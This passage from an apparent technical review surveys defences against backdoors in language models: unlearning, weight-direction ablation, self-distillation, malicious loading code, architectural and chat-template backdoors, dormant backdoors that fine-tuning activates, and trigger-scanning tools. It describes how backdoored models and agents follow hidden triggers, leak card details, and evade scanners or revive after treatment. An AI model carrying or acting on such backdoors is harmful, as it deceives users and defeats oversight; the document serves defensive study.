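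The main obstacle is that the defender must know what the unknown backdoor is for. Planting and then removing a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different purposes and removing them together, but warn that this would take more computing and could make the model less useful.

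### What happens to the original backdoor

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a similar procedure without assuming that the defender knows the backdoor's purpose. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent that handles files, email and bank transfers in a simulated environment. Each model started with one hidden backdoor. The researchers then installed a second one with a different trigger and action, and examined how the first had changed before they removed anything.

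| Result of installing the second backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Original erased | 56 |
| Original rerouted | 19 |
| Original partly kept | 10 |
| Original fully kept | 15 |
| Second backdoor failed to install | 15 |
| Total | 115 |

According to the paper's summary, 115 experiments erased about 56% of the original backdoors and left 44% still detectable. But those percentages are based only on the 100 experiments in which the second backdoor took hold. Confirmed erasures occurred in 49% of all 115 experiments.

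"Rerouted" means the model still recognised the original trigger but no longer carried out the original action. In eight of the 19 cases, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action at least half the time. A defender who stopped at this point could have a model with two working triggers, one of them still unknown.

The next step is to unlearn the second backdoor by training the model on examples that pair its trigger with harmless behaviour. Huang and colleagues tried two versions. The original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when they trained the model simply to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they trained it to point out the trigger and then decline the malicious action. These runs disproportionately involved original backdoors that had not fully survived the first step, so the results probably somewhat overstate how well the second step works.

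The original backdoor never survived intact when its trigger and the second backdoor's trigger were of the same general type, such as two locations or two languages. This rule would help a defender who knew the original trigger's type. No other factor the researchers examined clearly predicted the outcome, although a small follow-up suggests that the attacker's training data matters. The researchers rebuilt five backdoors that had survived well, using examples written by a different AI model. The rebuilt backdoors worked just as well at first, but installing a second backdoor erased four of them.

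An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. In models with two to four backdoors, installing another erased only 36% of the originals, compared with 56% in models with one. Unlearning still worked. The researchers took models in which at least one original backdoor had survived and unlearned only the one they had added. Of the 21 originals they checked, 19 ended below 5%.

A model can still respond internally to a trigger after it stops acting on it. Huang and colleagues examined one treated model with a tool that estimates which words each layer is pushing the model towards. The model answered normally when given the original trigger, but words connected with the trigger still ranked among the top ten in some intermediate layers. These words don't prove that the backdoor still works, because they also appeared in the untreated model on a harmless input that did not activate the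 backdoor. But they are consistent with the finding of Zhu, Wei and colleagues that a few poisoned examples can revive a backdoor after an apparently successful treatment.

All of this comes from one 8-billion-parameter model in one test environment.

### Cutting a direction out of the weights

If a trigger always pushes the activations in the same direction, a defender can edit the weights so that they no longer produce any output in that direction. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) presents a method called NEEDLE based on this idea. The defender must know the exact trigger and how the attacker inserts it into a prompt, so NEEDLE can remove an unknown backdoor only after another tool has found the trigger.

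The defender takes 100 prompts, runs each with and without the trigger, and averages the difference in activations at each layer. After a small adjustment, this gives a direction b, scaled to length 1. If W is the table of weights that writes a layer's output, the simplest edit is

W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

The term bᵀW measures how much of W's output lies along b, and the edit subtracts that amount. If b is (0.6, 0.8) and one column of W is (1, 2), the column's component along b is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the column leaves (−0.32, 0.24), whose component along b is 0.6 × (−0.32) + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.

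This simple edit also damages the model's safety, because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, it raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions and takes u, the part of b at right angles to all of them. The edit becomes

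W′ = W − u(bᵀW) ÷ (uᵀu)

The output along b still drops to zero because bᵀu equals uᵀu, and the output along the refusal directions does not change because u has no component along them. A program edits the middle and later layers one at a time and makes a small correction after each. In the same test, harmful answers rose by only 5.8 points. The edit requires no training and adds no computation when the model runs.

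### How NEEDLE compares with the alternatives

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four other treatments on backdoored versions of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. One backdoor made the model insult the user, another made it refuse ordinary requests, and a third made it add a fake secret key to code it wrote. They built each with two triggers, a made-up word and a statement of the current year. The table gives the ASR on 200 triggered prompts. Without treatment, it was between 97.5% and 100% in every row.

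| Model and behaviour | Trigger | SFT | SFT with trigger | CROW | BD-VAX | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insult | Word | 22.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 15% | 3% |
| Gemma, insult | Year | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma, refusal | Word | 100% | 0.5% | 24.5% | 96.5% | 0% |
| Gemma, refusal | Year | 100% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 71.5% | 6.5% |
| Gemma, code | Word | 98% | 84% | 2.5% | 29.5% | 0% |
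| Gemma, code | Year | 95% | 91.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Qwen, insult | Word | 3.5% | 1% | 10.5% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen, insult | Year | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen, refusal | Word | 92% | 0.5% | 92.5% | 54.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen, refusal | Year | 99.5% | 0.5% | 93.5% | 3% | 15.5% |
| Qwen, code | Word | 98.5% | 85.5% | 95.5% | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen, code | Year | 99% | 90% | 87% | 33% | 0% |

"SFT with trigger" means fine-tuning on ordinary prompts with the known trigger added, paired with normal answers. BD-VAX, from 2026, doesn't need the trigger. The defender trains six pairs of models, each with one clean and one deliberately backdoored model, and compares their weights to find the parts that backdoors tend to use. The defender then suppresses those parts in the suspect model and repairs it with fine-tuning.

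Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed most of the insult backdoors but hardly affected the code and refusal backdoors, so a user who tested it only on insults would have greatly overestimated it. The insult backdoors may have been easier to remove because they were weaker, not because of the type of behaviour. Kim and colleagues planted them with 1,000 examples, but used 2,000 for the code backdoors and 3,000 for the refusal ones.

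The fine-tuning was also very brief, with 100 examples and roughly 60 updates. Zhan and colleagues used 3,000 updates when they greatly weakened the backdoors in their software agents. The SFT column therefore shows the effect of a quick clean-up and provides little evidence about prolonged training.

The code rows also favour NEEDLE because it measured its direction on coding prompts, whereas all the fine-tuning treatments used Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The code backdoor acts only when the trigger comes with a request for code, and its makers trained the model to ignore the trigger otherwise. Adding the trigger to mostly non-coding prompts would therefore give training almost nothing to correct. This probably explains why SFT with the trigger failed on the code backdoor, though it reduced every other backdoor to 1% or less. On the refusal backdoors, SFT with the trigger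 did better than NEEDLE in three cases out of four.

Those backdoors are hard for NEEDLE to remove because they make the model refuse, and NEEDLE is designed to preserve the model's ability to refuse. This may be why it left 11.5% and 15.5% in Qwen.

The next table gives averages over the six backdoors in each model. "Ability lost" is the relative drop in scores on standard tests, so a negative number is an improvement. The harmful-answer columns show the percentage-point change in harmful answers to 749 harmful requests.

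| Treatment | Gemma: ASR | Ability lost | Harmful answers | Qwen: ASR | Ability lost | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.3% | −0.8% | +1.4 | 65.4% | −2.0% | −2.4 |
| SFT with trigger | 29.4% | −0.7% | +6.0 | 29.6% | −1.9% | +3.4 |
| CROW | 5.0% | 14.8% | +19.8 | 63.3% | 4.5% | +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | −1.6% | +6.5 | 27.8% | −3.9% | +1.4 |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 0.5% | +4.0 | 5.0% | 0.7% | −3.7 |

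CROW's successes came with a loss of ability, as did those of high learning rates in image models. On Gemma, where CROW had a good result, the model with the code backdoor and the word trigger fell from 73% to 40% on following instructions. On Qwen's refusal backdoors, CROW lowered the test scores by only 1% to 2% but hardly reduced the ASR, and harmful answers still rose by six to nine percentage points. The size of the change to a model can't fully explain whether its backdoor is removed, though. On Gemma's refusal backdoors, SFT shifted the model's ordinary answers about as much as CROW did but did nothing to remove the backdoors.

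Harmful answers in the six Qwen models fell on average after NEEDLE was applied, but only because they fell by 28.5 points in one model. They rose by an average of 1.2 points in the other five.

NEEDLE also worked on a Gemma model three times the size, where it cut the ASR from 100% to 0.5%, and on two models whose backdoors came from full fine-tuning rather than LoRA. These three tests all used the insult backdoor. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor removed this way comes back with further training.

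### Distillation from the model itself

Distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the old one, takes nearly as much compute as training from scratch. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs much less compute and uses the backdoored model as the teacher for a copy of itself.

The teacher is a frozen copy that sees only prompts without the trigger, on which it behaves normally. The student starts from the same weights and sees each prompt both with and without the trigger. Training adjusts the student until its predictions match the teacher's in both cases:

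loss = D(teacher without trigger, student with trigger) + D(teacher without trigger, student without trigger)

D measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The first term trains the student to ignore the trigger, and the second keeps its ordinary answers unchanged. The teacher supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to write them.

Wang and colleagues ran 40 tests on four models, all masked diffusion language models, which fill in many words of an answer at once. With 512 unlabelled prompts and 600 training steps, the average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, while average answer quality went from 3.57 to 3.56 out of 5. The largest single drop in quality was from 3.76 to 3.38. The experiments don't cover models that write one word after another, as most chat models do.

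This method also needs the trigger. The team's tool, UNMASK, identified the trigger word in 94% to 100% of inputs that contained one, but someone who has just downloaded a model might not have such an input until an attacker uses the backdoor.

### What the defender has to supply

The requirements below are those of the tests described above. RECIPE is missing because it belongs to an earlier generation of models.

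| Method | Prior knowledge | Data | Other models | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-mixing | Which original the download came from | 64 labelled examples | Clean original | One short fine-tuning run |
| CROW | None | 100 clean examples | None | About 60 updates |
| BD-VAX | None | At least 700 clean examples, plus made-up backdoor examples | 12 models that the defender trains | 12 training runs and a repair |
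| Dummy backdoor | Purpose of the backdoor | 400 examples with the dummy trigger, plus refusals | None | Two fine-tuning runs |
| Second backdoor in an agent | None | Records of normal and triggered tasks | A model to write the records | Two fine-tuning runs on an 80 GB graphics processor |
| NEEDLE | Exact trigger | 100 prompts in two versions, plus 200 answers to harmful requests | A classifier that recognises refusals | No training |
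| Self-distillation | Exact trigger | 512 unlabelled prompts | Frozen copy of the same model | 600 training steps |

The methods that require the least knowledge are also the least reliable. CROW and BD-VAX need only the suspect file and some clean text, but each left an attack success rate above 70% on some of the backdoors in Kim and colleagues' comparison. Installing a second backdoor and then unlearning it worked better without knowledge of the original, but only in one kind of agent.

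Several of these methods need tuning that users may not expect. Kim and colleagues had to run CROW on Gemma, and BD-VAX on both models, in a different number format because the calculations otherwise failed. Huang and colleagues found that a learning rate suitable for installing one backdoor could ruin the agent when they installed another. In one case, task success fell to 4% at their standard rate, compared with 77% at a lower rate and 38% at a higher one. Measurements of the backdoor itself did not reveal this damage.

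These methods have had little testing against attackers who know which treatment to expect. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the dummy method against such attackers, and Kim and colleagues list the same gap for NEEDLE. Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK against attackers who had adapted to it, but those tests covered finding the trigger, not removing the backdoor. The attackers in Das and colleagues' study had every advantage in training but did not tailor their backdoors to CROW, and one of their attacks still kept much of its effect. The low attack success rates therefore apply to backdoors whose makers had not prepared for the treatment, although attackers could read these papers and prepare.

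## Hidden parts that retraining cannot reach or can activate

The treatments described so far change only a model's weights. A download usually contains other parts that training leaves unchanged, such as instructions for rebuilding the model, a description of its structure and, in a chat model, a template that formats each conversation.

Anything hidden outside the weights can outlast any amount of fine-tuning, and some of it can outlast retraining from scratch. Researchers have also built a backdoor that stays inactive in the weights until the user's own fine-tuning activates it.

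### Loading code

Fine-tuning cannot stop malicious code that runs when a model is loaded, because loading happens first. The risk comes from how programs save complicated objects. A table of numbers is easy to write to a file and read back, but a whole model, with its layers and settings, needs instructions for rebuilding it. Programmers call saving an object serialisation and rebuilding it deserialisation.

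According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a pickle file stores these instructions as a small program that Python runs whenever someone loads the file. Python carries out every instruction in the program, including any harmful ones.

Digregorio and colleagues found their six vulnerabilities in two systems that were supposed to avoid this by describing a model as plain data. One is Keras, which has a setting called safe mode. The other is Skops, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022 for saving models from the scikit-learn library. Both describe a model in JSON, an ordinary text format for data. The loading program still has to turn that description into working objects, and the researchers found gaps in the checks it makes when doing so.

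Repairing safe mode took several attempts. Keras's developers first restricted what a model file could call, but the researchers got round the restriction using functions from Keras itself. They also found that safe mode had no effect on models in an older Keras format, and that Keras gave no warning of this. Google's security team told them that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, because "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". Developers had fixed all three Keras flaws by version 3.11.3 and all three Skops flaws by version 0.13.0. But many people don't update, and Keras releases from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones.

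With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded their test files to the site several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labeled two of the three malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. It also labeled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe".

Reassuring names affect how people judge the risk. In a survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, respondents rated their comfort with loading a stranger's Keras model at an average of 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on. The number who worried about the file running arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8. The sample was small and came partly from social media, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

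PyTorch's weights-only setting is stricter, since it accepts little besides numbers. The user then has to get the code for the model's structure separately, and that code could also be malicious if it comes from the same stranger. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes a flaw in the setting that let a malicious file corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code.

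### Custom code and fine-tuning tools

Some models come with their own Python code, which the loading program fetches from the model's page. Santos (2026), a study of five model-sharing platforms, calls this a critical security concern. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models, has a setting that lets users refuse such code, but it has not always worked. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-5241*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, a configuration file in the download could override the setting for one type of model in version 5.2.0. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes another flaw with the same effect.

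CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Note VU#456290* (2026) reports a milder flaw in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, which could save a model's code to the user's disk before asking for permission but still waited for permission to run it. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that three flaws in Diffusers, the Hugging Face library for image generators, let a model run code on any machine that loaded it.

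Fine-tuning tools have had the same problem, which matters most to someone trying to clean a model. Versions of Axolotl before 0.19.0 could run code from the model a user chose to fine-tune, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-86169* (2026). Rapid7's *CVE-2026-58116* describes a similar flaw in LLaMA-Factory, up to version 0.9.5, which always allows models to run custom code when it loads them. Rapid7 describes an attacker who already has access to the tool's web interface, but a user who unknowingly selected a malicious model there would also run its code, which could infect the computer before training began.

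The replacement that works is a file that can hold only weights, usually in the safetensors format, combined with structure code from a trusted library. Corgea's *vllm*, an advisory about a pickle flaw in a popular program for running language models, notes that safetensors files are not vulnerable to that flaw. Converting a suspect pickle file to safetensors at home doesn't avoid the danger, because an ordinary converter has to open the pickle first.

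### Backdoors in the structure

A file that contains only numbers still has to be loaded into a network structure, and that structure can contain a backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* tested such a backdoor in image classifiers, using a tiny checkerboard in the corner of the picture as the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the tampered network classified 80.2% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 81.4% for an untampered one. With the checkerboard added, the tampered network's accuracy fell to 10.0%, no better than random guessing, while the untampered network still scored 77.8%.

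Fine-tuning did not help. In the traffic-sign test that weakened or removed the weight-based backdoors, the architectural one remained active.

They then replaced every weight in three backdoored networks with a random number and retrained the networks from scratch to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. This removed the backdoors that depended on the old weights, and the trigger affected those networks no more than it affected a clean one. The architectural backdoor still worked: adding the checkerboard cut that network's accuracy to about an eighth, the level of random guessing, and in the paper's examples the network labelled every face as Will Smith. The researchers trained each network 50 times and found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

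New weights don't help because the backdoor has none. At one point in the network, the next layer receives

h_θ(x) + g(x)

where x is the picture, h_θ is the result of the ordinary layers with their weights θ, and g is the result of the hidden component. The hidden component takes its input straight from the picture and contains no weights. It gives zero for an ordinary picture and a very large number for one with the trigger.

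Suppose h is 0.3 for some picture, and the trigger raises g from 0 to 50. The next layer then receives 50.3, far outside the range it has learned to handle. If retraining changes h to −0.7, the next layer receives 49.3, which is just as disruptive. Training can't adjust g, because g has no weights. It also doesn't change the other weights to compensate for g, because g is zero on every clean picture and so never affects the loss.

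This explanation also implies that training should succeed if the hidden component sometimes reacts to ordinary pictures. Those reactions cause errors during training, so training can adjust the surrounding weights to cancel the component out. The researchers used an automated search to design other architectural backdoors, and nearly all of them disappeared within a few epochs of fine-tuning, which the researchers attribute to these accidental activations.

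An attacker could use the surviving backdoor to make the network fail, but could not control which wrong answer it gave. This allowed sabotage but not impersonation of a particular person. The experiments covered only image classifiers. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) extended the idea to language models by tampering with the computational graph, the list of calculations stored in some model formats. Their backdoor bypassed the model's safeguards against harmful content.

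The remedy is to replace both the structure and the weights, or to keep the weights and take the structure from the original developer. Someone who has to use the downloaded structure can check it for a path from the input to the output that bypasses all the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* recommends rejecting any design with such a path. It also suggests inspecting the structure for unusual components, by eye or with software that flags parts whose output always stays within the same limits.

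A strange component may not stand out. People often copy model definitions from one another's projects, and according to the paper, even standard designs such as ResNet circulate in several slightly different versions. Networks designed by automated search are so irregular that a person would have trouble spotting anything odd.

### Chat templates

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text. A short program called the chat template builds this text every time the user sends a message. It combines the system instructions, the user's message and any earlier replies, and adds markers that show where each begins.

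Someone who alters the chat template can have it add a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase. The model itself can be clean, and it obeys the hidden instruction because its makers trained it to follow instructions. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested this in 18 models from seven families without changing any weights. The models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger phrase was present. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters answered only 0.2% correctly. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible, so a reader who didn't know the subject would have had no reason to doubt them.

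Without the trigger, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average. In a second test, the altered templates made the models insert a link the attacker chose. This worked about 90% of the time when the link was visible and 81% when it was hidden in the formatting. The models inserted the link only when both the altered template and the trigger were present.

Agents with altered templates could do more damage. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents' security, one model followed the hidden instructions in 61% of cases and another in 69%. A third model, which reasons at length before acting, followed them in only 19%. Fogel and colleagues don't regard this as real protection, because many of the attacks failed when the model ran out of space for its reasoning or concentrated on the user's task. A web-browsing agent sent the shopper's card details to the attacker's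 server in all four trials, then completed the purchase as usual.

Fine-tuning can't remove a template backdoor, because the template is text stored separately from the weights. If a conversation in the clean training data doesn't contain the trigger, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original, so the model learns the same things with either one. Even retraining from scratch wouldn't help a user who then put the altered template back.

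Fine-tuning might even make a model more likely to obey hidden instructions. Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, reports that the attack worked better on models that scored higher for following instructions, so training that raises those scores could also strengthen the attack. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Altered templates are a particular concern with GGUF, a format that packs the weights, the template and other settings into a single file. Large developers usually release models at full precision, and volunteers make most of the quantised GGUF files that people run at home. By April 2026, Hugging Face held over 1.8 million of these files. The altered files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded passed all the site's automated scans.

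Attackers have started to use templates too. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found five malicious models in November. In the main campaign, attackers put malware at the end of the model file, after the weights, and altered the template so that the model printed a command that would unpack the malware.

Unlike a backdoor in the weights, an altered template is readable, and comparing it with the original developer's version reveals any change. Fogel recommends making this comparison before using a model. Reading the template without the original is less reliable, because the malicious part took up fewer than ten lines in files that can be hundreds of lines long. A difference doesn't prove tampering, since some people change templates for legitimate reasons, such as letting a model use tools. A user who doesn't need those changes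 can restore the original template. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which sells protection against such attacks, but the comparison requires no special product.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

Fine-tuning can also strengthen a backdoor in the weights. In the formula from Kurita and colleagues, this happens when the dot product of the backdoor gradient and the clean gradient is positive. With a backdoor gradient of (2, 1), a clean gradient of (3, −1) and a learning rate of 0.1, the dot product is 5 and one training step lowers the backdoor loss by 0.5. An attacker who can roughly predict how a user's training will change the weights could exploit this.

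In *Dormant Backdoor* (AAAI 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues built a backdoor that is almost inactive when the user downloads the model. They tested it in CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. To simulate the user, they fine-tuned CLIP with LoRA on 16 clean pictures per category from one of five datasets that the attacker had not used. The table compares the attack success rate (ASR) of this backdoor with that of an ordinary BadNets backdoor.

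| Pictures used for fine-tuning | BadNets before | BadNets after | Dormant before | Dormant after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 91.2% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| Flowers | 99.5% | 20.6% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| Food | 99.8% | 40.2% | 0.6% | 99.6% |
| Pets | 99.4% | 57.0% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| Scenes | 97.9% | 63.6% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

The same fine-tuning weakened one backdoor and activated the other. A user who checked only the model's ordinary accuracy would not have noticed, because after fine-tuning that accuracy was within two percentage points of an untampered model's on all five datasets.

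Changing the training settings made little difference. Li and colleagues varied them one at a time on the pictures of everyday objects, and the final attack success rate (ASR) was never below 94%. It was 96.5% after full fine-tuning and 95.7% when they raised the learning rate tenfold, a change that has helped against ordinary backdoors. With prompt tuning, which trains extra inputs and leaves the original weights unchanged, it was 94.1%.

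Seven existing defences failed to flag the dormant backdoor, although all seven caught BadNets. Li and colleagues explain that these tools look for a backdoor that already works, and before fine-tuning there was hardly anything to find. A clean result on a fresh download is therefore weak evidence that the model will be safe after the user has trained it.

Earlier backdoors of this kind required the attacker to have the user's training data or something very similar. Li and colleagues say that theirs requires no knowledge of the user's task, which would make it much more practical. However, they chose the first category in each dataset as the attacker's target, so it isn't clear how much a real attacker would need to know about the user's categories. They also tested only versions of CLIP, so the rates may not carry over to chat models.

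Li and colleagues call for defences that monitor the fine-tuning process but don't offer one. A user can avoid the problem by starting from weights obtained directly from a trusted developer. Any check for backdoors should also take place after the last round of training, when any backdoor of this kind would be active, though Li and colleagues don't show that the seven tools would find it then.

### Changes of hardware and precision

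A hidden behaviour can also depend on the machine that runs the model. Different chips round numbers differently, so the same weights can produce slightly different results. *Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, demonstrates a language model that behaved normally on an Nvidia graphics processor but ran a command on the computer when the same weights were used on an Apple chip. CertiK advises auditing a model on the hardware that will run it.

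Quantisation rounds a model's weights much more coarsely than a change of chip rounds its results. It also changes the model's ordinary answers somewhat, as Wood and Stringer measured in TinyLlama. Testing the full-precision model therefore doesn't fully cover the quantised copy that many people run at home. If a user fine-tunes a model and then quantises it, the quantised version is the one to test, on the user's own machine and with the template they use every day.

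## Why it is hard to confirm that a model is clean

Testing the copy of a model that will run on the user's machine helps only if the test can find a backdoor. In nearly all the experiments described so far, the researchers knew the trigger, usually because they had planted the backdoor themselves. A user who has downloaded a model and fine-tuned it on clean data doesn't know the trigger, so they can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) before or after fine-tuning.

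### Testing without the trigger

Suppose a user sends the model 300 prompts, picked at random from the kind of work it will do, and every answer is fine. If the model misbehaves on a share p of such prompts, the chance of seeing no bad answer in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so the user can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on no more than about 1% of prompts of this kind. (Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same limit.)

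The limit doesn't apply to prompts with a trigger that was absent from the 300 test prompts. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million, the chance that the test included it is 0.03%, and the user would need to test about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. The attacker knows the trigger, so a backdoor that almost never activates in ordinary use can still work every time the attacker wants it to.

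Even a researcher who has the trigger can be too easily reassured by a low ASR. If 2% of triggered inputs still work and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. With the 7% to 20% that Zhan and colleagues measured after ordinary fine-tuning, success would be almost certain. Real attempts may not be independent, because the same few inputs might work every time while the rest never do. Repeating a failed input would then gain the attacker nothing, but an input that worked once could be used again.

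A measured attack success rate of zero still has a margin of error. If none of 100 triggered inputs works, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The risk depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, and an agent that reads strangers' web pages all day allows far more than a model that one person uses offline.

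### Ordinary test scores

Standard benchmarks measure performance on ordinary tasks, and a backdoored model usually does well on these before treatment. A good score after treatment therefore shows only that the treatment did little damage.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, measured how much a backdoor affects these scores. They built roughly 800 backdoored language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and trained matching clean models on the same data without the poisoned examples. Averaged over four standard tests, the backdoored models' accuracy was within about 2.5% of the clean models'.

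Scores did differ more on one of the four tests, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. They shifted by up to 10%, falling in models with a backdoor that switched off refusals and rising in models with a backdoor that made answers negative in tone. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating an unusual TruthfulQA score as a warning sign. But they could recognise a score as unusual because they had a matching clean model, which their study assumes a defender lacks. A user who sees only one score can't tell whether a backdoor or harmless fine-tuning changed it.

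### Relearning after apparent removal

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether a low ASR means that a backdoor is gone. They planted backdoors in image networks and applied five removal methods, which made the ASR very low. They then trained each network for five more epochs on 1,000 pictures, most of them clean. The number of poisoned pictures was less than 1% of the number used to create the backdoor, or fewer than 50 if the attacker had used 5,000.

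The backdoor came back after all five treatments. On average, ASR rose again by about 82 percentage points in networks treated with one of the strongest methods, and by about 85 points in those treated with another, feature shift tuning, which members of the same team had proposed a year before. Networks that had never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same brief training, as they did in later tests by Zhu, Wei and colleagues.

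Networks do not always relearn the backdoor. When the researchers used the real trigger to train networks to give the correct answer whenever it appeared, the ASR stayed low through the same five epochs. Min and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each treatment had moved the weights away from those of the backdoored model, measured along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The weaker treatments had left the weights close enough for a little training to bring the backdoor back. A new method that pushes the weights further along this line, using an estimate of the trigger instead of the real one, made the backdoors considerably harder to revive.

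Trying to revive a backdoor is a stricter check than measuring the ASR, but it requires poisoned examples, so a user without the trigger can't run it either. The experiments also covered only image networks. Research on unlearning, which tries to make language models forget dangerous knowledge, offers a parallel. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models treated this way and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Traces of a trigger can also remain in the intermediate layers of a backdoored agent after the behaviour has stopped.

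### Microsoft's scanner

Since testing at random won't reveal a trigger, a defender could try to extract it from the model. Trying every possible string is practical only for the shortest triggers. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, and even 32,000 tokens allow 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², different five-token strings. A computer that tested a million per second would need about a billion years to try them all.

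*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search. It requires the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger, no clean copy of the model and no further training. The scanner relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models memorised the poisoned examples especially well.

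The scan has four steps:

1. The program gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word. The resulting text often includes poisoned examples, complete with the trigger.
2. It collects strings that recur across the 510 outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of a few simple questions and measures three effects: whether the model processes the string almost separately from the question, whether its output becomes more predictable, and whether its answers move away from the usual ones. It keeps the ten strings with the strongest combined effect.
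4. It tries those ten on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the output drastically.

Predictability here means low entropy. The entropy is 2 bits when a model gives four possible next words equal probability, and zero when it gives one word a probability of 1. A trigger that always produces the same sentence pushes the entropy towards zero.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat a fixed sentence, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In the five misses, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third ranked it too low. The scanner also detected five of six models with a backdoor that makes them insert security flaws into code. In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code.

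An inexact match is often enough, because many backdoors also respond to parts of their trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, just one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers, which Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge as a possible weakness of their scanner. This may not be enough to defeat it, since the scanner recovered the exact trigger from all 12 fixed-sentence versions of Phi-4-mini, even though they responded less to partial triggers than the other models did.

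None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, but the calculation used for the 300 prompts gives an upper limit of about 21% for the false-alarm rate. A user can easily investigate a false alarm by typing in the reported string and seeing what happens, but a clean result gives them nothing similar to check.

The scanner may also depend more on the type of behaviour than its description implies. For fixed sentences, the last step measured how alike the answers to different questions became; for code, it measured the share with security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could design measures for other behaviours. Without a suitable measure, the scanner might list the right string and still pass a model that, say, recommends one company's products. Microsoft adds that the method may miss triggers a developer has planted as a fingerprint to identify a model, and recommends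 it as one layer of defence, not a "silver bullet".

The published tests of the scanner used models with working backdoors, not models that someone had already tried to clean. Clean training might erase the poisoned text a model has memorized but leave some of the backdoor in place. The scanner would then have nothing to extract. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Other searches for a trigger

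Hughes and colleagues assumed a defender who knows which bad behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. Their simplest method tried about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, on roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the list themselves, so the result shows how well it stands out once somebody tries it. A defender could try every token in the vocabulary, but not every longer phrase. Three more sophisticated search methods never found the planted trigger and instead converged on strings that break down a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

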